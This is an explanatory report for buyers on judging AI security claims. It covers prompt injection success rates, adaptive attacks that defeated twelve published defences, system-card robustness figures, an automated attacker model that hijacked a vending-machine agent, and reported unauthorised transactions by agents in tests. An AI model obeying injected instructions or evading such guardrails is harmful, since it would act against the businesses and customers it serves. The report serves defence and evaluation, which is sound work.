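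Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with research papers from four major security conferences and with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies. Both the companies and the academics concentrated on technical flaws, while most of the recorded incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful or false output.

The incidents don't show that both are studying the wrong problem. They came from a public database to which journalists, users and researchers submit cases. The database probably favours failures that outsiders can see, as OWASP's records may have done with misinformation. The data also ends in December 2024, before most companies had given models tools that could do much damage.

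The missing channels also distort the count of technical flaws. A company that invites reports and pays for them will have a longer list of known flaws than one that ignores them, even if its product is safer. So the boiler company should be wary of choosing a supplier because its product has few published flaws. Piao and colleagues found that the policies of generative AI application sellers typically didn't mention AI, so a buyer may have to ask whether the supplier accepts reports of prompt injection and how quickly it responds.

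The 36% is a share of companies, unweighted by size. Companies that develop models were the most likely to state which AI reports they accept, and they have far more users than a typical small application, so the share of users without protection could be quite different.

### What vendors know that researchers don't

Vendors have access to evidence that universities can't easily get. Check Point Research obtained the internal messages of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. In them, members compared commercial chatbots to find the one with the weakest safety rules. The group's administrator built a management tool in three days with AI's help, but warned the others that they still had to understand what they were doing.

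The same vendor report also plays down some threats. It describes criminals' plans to run open-weight models on their own machines as "more aspirational than practical", because the models made more mistakes and needed expensive hardware. One member of The Gentlemen recommended a version of the Qwen model with its safeguards removed, but the group admitted it didn't know how to run a local model on stolen data. Criminals had also lost interest in chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT, where a breach exposed the payment details of over 19,000 customers.

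Check Point's finding can be right even though AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leaders. AISI measured what such a model can do when experts set it up, while Check Point observed what one group managed with the models it had. The Gentlemen's messages are also slightly older than the strongest open-weight models that AISI tested in July. Together, the findings suggest that a lack of skill was part of what held ordinary criminals back. That obstacle will shrink if somebody packages the models to be easy to run.

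Academic work has weaknesses too. It can be slow. Khodayari and colleagues analysed web pages collected in October 2025, so their paper already describes an older web. It can also test attackers who hardly exist, as Grosse and colleagues found when they compared the access to training data that researchers assumed with the access that companies allowed. Researchers who do not work with a vendor usually have to study public material, which is why no count of injections in company inboxes is as careful as the one for websites.

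Whether the publisher sells something is therefore only a rough guide to how reliable its research is. The method in MIT's paper was useless despite the university's name, while Volexity, a company, gave other defenders the means to check its work.

### Questions to ask of a reported figure

A few questions catch most of these problems, and someone without technical training can ask them:

1. What did the publisher count: attempts, weaknesses, incidents, breaches, criminal groups or opinions?
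2. What total is the percentage a share of, and who is missing from it?
3. What period does it cover, and did the definition or the sample change since the figure it is compared with?
4. How could the person who reported the event have known that AI was involved?
5. Has anyone with separate data found something similar?
6. Does the original source make the claim that the article or salesperson attributes to it?
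7. What does the publisher sell, and would the advice still make sense if the figure were half as large?

Check Point Research reports that attackers in a campaign called Bissa Scanner stole login details for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally left open to the internet. The number of affected companies could be much smaller, since one careless company may expose dozens of files. Nobody says how many files the attackers examined, so a company can't use the figure to estimate how likely it is to be a victim. AI's role is easier to establish here than usual, because the attackers stole keys to AI accounts. Check Point also links to an outside investigation of the campaign, which readers can compare with its summary.

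Check Point sells security products, but the boiler company doesn't need one to fix this problem. It can look for exposed configuration files on its own web server, then move and replace any keys it finds. That would be worth an afternoon's work whether the true number was 15,000 or 300.

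## Do defences work as well as their makers report?

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The makers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested with fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones, whereas Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence. A vendor's own tests may well support its claim that a filter stops 99% of prompt injections, even if attacks fitted to that filter could succeed far more often.

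### How testers score a defence

Testers score a defence by its attack success rate, but developers often publish the percentage of attacks that failed, so "99% robust" means that 1% of the attacks succeeded.

A buyer also needs to know the false alarm rate, because a filter that blocked every email would stop every injection. Suppose the boiler company receives 10,000 emails, ten of which contain injections. A filter that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would flag nine injections and about 100 harmless emails. A clerk who checked the flagged emails would find that about eleven out of twelve were harmless, and might soon stop reading them carefully.

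The choice of attacks matters as much as either rate. A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and lets testers compare one version of a product with the next. But people usually wrote those attacks for other systems, and a maker can unintentionally fit a defence to them, for example by training it on similar attacks. An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to adapt the next one to the defence, as a determined criminal would.

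### From one attempt to a hundred

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a model resists every attack in 99 scenarios and fails every time in one. Its average attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker succeeds on the first attempt in the weak scenario and never succeeds in the others, even after 100 attempts. Learning makes repeated attempts more useful, because an attacker who studies each failure is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

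Anthropic's tests of two Claude models show how far the simple formula's estimate can be from the measured result. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which operated a computer through its screen in the test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark called ART.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts, measured | Many attempts, if independent |
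|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, ART | 0.6% | 4.8% (100 attempts) | 45% |

In both tests, attackers probably failed at every attempt in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Even if the average success rate is low, the boiler company is therefore still at risk if its own assistant resembles one of the weak scenarios.

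### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on the best ones. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives attack success rates, and a dash means there is no separate figure for fixed attacks.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
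|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | – | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | – | Every case tested |
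| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | – | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Near zero | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

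RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, and the others mainly address prompt injection. The rates are a poor basis for ranking the defences because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one using its maker's own procedure.

Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

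These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors could use the detector's own confidence score. Someone attacking the boiler company would see at most the assistant's reply. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how much effort an attacker would need to get past each defence. Their results are strong evidence that none of the twelve is reliable against a capable attacker, but they can't be used to estimate how many real attackers would get through. Some of the tests also used models that are now old, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

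Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have an interest in how buyers compare their models with other companies' security products. But Google also makes Model Armor, one of the detectors the researchers defeated. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where they got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

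### Training against an attacker that adapts

In July 2026 OpenAI described its own adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and rewarded the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

GPT-Red found a successful attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Nasr and colleagues had earlier compared human and automated attackers on a selection of cases, and the humans succeeded in all of them while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The tests differ, but automated attackers have probably improved a great deal since 2025. This makes adaptive testing easier for defenders, and eventually for criminals too. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

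OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is progress, since one class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10% of the time. But the 0.05% was measured with the same attacker that supplied the training examples. On an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0% of scenarios.

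### Prompt injection figures in system cards

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model, including its safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, which use GPT-Red. In Gray Swan's test, with safeguards on, the attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%. If the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's tests had applied there and the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 3%.

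The choice of model also makes a large difference. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for another model in the same family as Astra. If OpenAI used the same test for both, GPT-6 Sol fails on indirect injections almost 14 times as often as Astra (2.87% versus 0.21%). Both models score 99.99% against direct injections, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would miss the difference.

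| Model (2026) | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
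| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect injections | – | 2.87% |

The Fable 5 figure comes from a digital agency's summary of Anthropic's card (Digital Applied, 2026). The summary also gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The still older Opus 4.6 scored 0%, but the tests may have been different, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's models got worse and then improved.

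Safeguards on Opus 4.6 reduced the success rate in the computer-use test by about a quarter. The rates without and with safeguards match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards led to just three fewer successes.

*Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that Gemini models were the most vulnerable of the 14 models Anthropic tested on ART in April, with an attack success rate of up to 75.6% over 100 attempts. Anthropic competes with Google, so it had an interest in that result, which may not apply to Google's newer models.

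OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models with new system cards in November, so a buyer should look up the exact model and version its application will use.

### Why a customer's results may differ

Opus 4.6's results range from 0% to 78.6% depending on the kind of work. The boiler company's assistant reads email, searches a document store and calls tools that the company's developers wrote, but it does no coding or computer use. A badly designed tool or a confusing system prompt could make the assistant easier to fool than the same model was in the model developer's tests, while a narrow task with few tools could make it safer.

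The boiler company also has to find out which safeguards it is getting. A developer may test a model with extra classifiers around it, but those classifiers will help the company only if they also run when the company's own software calls the model.

Gray Swan's test is also limited because its 1,810 attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra. However, the organisers had selected the attacks, so they may be harder to resist than most real ones. The benchmark is also not completely independent of the developers. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote a paper on a large public competition in indirect injection with staff of Gray Swan and two government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

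The boiler company can test its own assistant, but a small test proves little. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises companies to test document search, uploads and connections to other software, not only the model. For the boiler company, that means sending test emails through the whole system and checking which tools the assistant ran.

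### Independent tests of security products

Buyers of antivirus software can consult laboratories that compare products, and similar tests for AI security products are beginning. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (4 March 2026) is a plan for testing products that inspect a language model's inputs and outputs. SecureIQLab designed the plan to comply with a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) but takes sole responsibility for its content, so compliance does not mean that AMTSO endorses any product or result.

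SecureIQLab's plan divides protection into input, retrieval and output layers. Input tests include direct and indirect injections, attacks in several languages, and floods of requests. Retrieval tests cover poisoned documents and leaks between customers who share a database. Output tests include attempts to extract personal data, hidden instructions and another user's information. SecureIQLab also plans to measure false alarms and how hard each product is to install and run, which vendors have less reason to advertise.

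Some of the tests depend on both the security product and the application SecureIQLab attached it to. One checks whether database queries written by a model are made safe before they run, and another checks whether the application makes generated web code harmless. Ordinary software should do both jobs, so a buyer would want to know whether a good result came from the product or the application.

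The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and MCP. It includes a test of excessive agency but no evaluation of the whole system that runs an agent, so the boiler company would still have to test its refund and email tools itself. The plan's categories follow OWASP's 2025 list, which OWASP has since revised.

SecureIQLab says it will test obfuscated prompts and manipulation over several turns, which is more demanding than testing a list of well-known phrases. Readers of a product's score should also check whether the testers adapted their attacks to that product's responses. If the testers didn't, the score may fall as sharply under adaptive attack as the scores of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied.

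### Are imperfect filters worth buying?

Sander Schulhoff, a co-author of that study, thinks most of these products are not worth buying. Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* describes a typical sale in two steps. A vendor first runs an automated attacker against the customer's model and finds alarming failures, then sells the customer a guardrail, usually another model that classifies inputs and outputs as harmful or safe. Schulhoff argues that the first step reveals little, because such tools find failures in every model, and that the guardrail does not solve the problem and may make the customer overconfident.

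He also argues that most companies don't need this protection. A chatbot with no tools or private data can't do much damage, a document search with correct permissions can't reveal what the user isn't allowed to see, and an agent that runs code can run it in a sandbox. His main example of a system in danger is an assistant that can read and send email, like the boiler company's.

His argument from large numbers is weaker. He argues that a claim to stop 99% of attacks has little meaning because there are more possible prompts than anyone could test. But there are also more possible passwords than anyone could try, and that makes a good password safer. The strength of a defence depends on how quickly an attacker can find an input that works, so the results of adaptive testing are much better evidence for his case than the number of possible prompts.

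Schulhoff also has a commercial interest. He runs HackAPrompt, which organises competitions in attacking AI systems, and his team offers courses, a certificate, private testing and security advice. His first recommendation is to hire an expert or retrain the security team, and he points readers to his own course. But he also says most companies should stop paying for tests that attack only the model, which could reduce business for testing firms, including his own. His interests are a reason to check his advice, though much of it matches advice from people who sell no such courses, such as David C at the NCSC.

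Nasr and colleagues are less dismissive of filters than Schulhoff is in his own article. They found that detectors are fairly easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them "a useful—but limited—component" of a defence. Blocking such attacks matters because most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were crude. OpenAI calls prompt injection a "hard, open problem" and combines several layers of protection.

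Adding layers of defence helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If a filter misses 10% of injections, the model obeys 1%, and these failures are independent, only 0.1% of injections would succeed. But an attacker can look for injections that defeat both. If every injection the model obeyed also got past the filter, the success rate would still be 1%. When Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrails, their attacks continued to work.

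Schulhoff reports that guardrails did not discourage participants in his competitions, but they had come to break the system, and some real attackers may move on to an easier target. A filter can also record failed attempts, so the boiler company could send all further emails from a suspicious address to a clerk. That would make it harder for an attacker to try 100 times, although someone with many addresses could still manage it.

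Whether a filter is worth buying depends on what happens when it misses an injection. It is reasonable if a miss would produce an odd draft for a clerk to correct, but it is a poor substitute for permissions if a miss could expose every customer's address.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to use ordinary software to limit the consequences. OpenAI showed both the strength and the weakness of this approach when it had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

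The attack succeeded, but it could not push the price below the system's minimum of $0.50. That minimum was too low to prevent a loss. A rule against selling items below cost would have protected the owner much better, and a rule that customers may cancel only their own orders would have stopped the third attack.

An approval step also has to be enforced outside the model to be reliable. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. In tests with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions, this policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These reductions are useful, but a model that has been deceived or has made a mistake may not ask. If the payment system itself requires a clerk's approval, the model can't skip that step.

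More ambitious designs apply the same idea to a whole agent. One such system, CaMeL, makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. Ordinary software then checks each action against rules about where data came from and where it may go. An injected instruction can't add a step to the plan, and the rules can stop private data from reaching an address an attacker supplied.

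Schulhoff wrote that CaMeL fails to stop attacks when a task requires an agent both to read and to send email. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had misdescribed the system and that this kind of attack does not work against it. The case for designs like CaMeL is therefore stronger than the original article suggested.

CaMeL and similar systems, such as FIDES and Progent, have been tested by their developers only on fixed sets of attacks. This is less worrying than it is for a filter, because these systems enforce rules in ordinary software, which do not depend on recognising an attack. But the rules may have gaps that a fixed set of attacks does not reveal.

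These designs also make an assistant less useful. CaMeL works best when a trusted user makes the request and only the data is suspect. At the boiler company, the request comes from a stranger, so the company would have to write the plans in advance: identify the account, find that customer's order, and reply to the address on file. The assistant could not help a woman who writes from her own address about her father's boiler, though a clerk could do so in a few minutes.

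Suppose the company receives 300 emails a day, and a clerk needs three minutes for each one that the assistant can't handle. Restrictions that exclude 12% of emails create 108 minutes of work a day, while a filter that wrongly blocks 1% creates only nine. Vendors can fairly point to this difference, but in return for the extra 99 minutes, the company gets a limit that still holds when an attacker fools the model. It could reduce the extra work by restricting only the actions that could do serious harm and letting the assistant answer general questions from anyone.

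Neither approach prevents every bad result, because a hijacked assistant can still misuse its permissions. To find out how much damage is still possible, the company can skip the injection and give a tester the assistant's account and tools in a copy of the system, then ask how much harm they could do in an afternoon.
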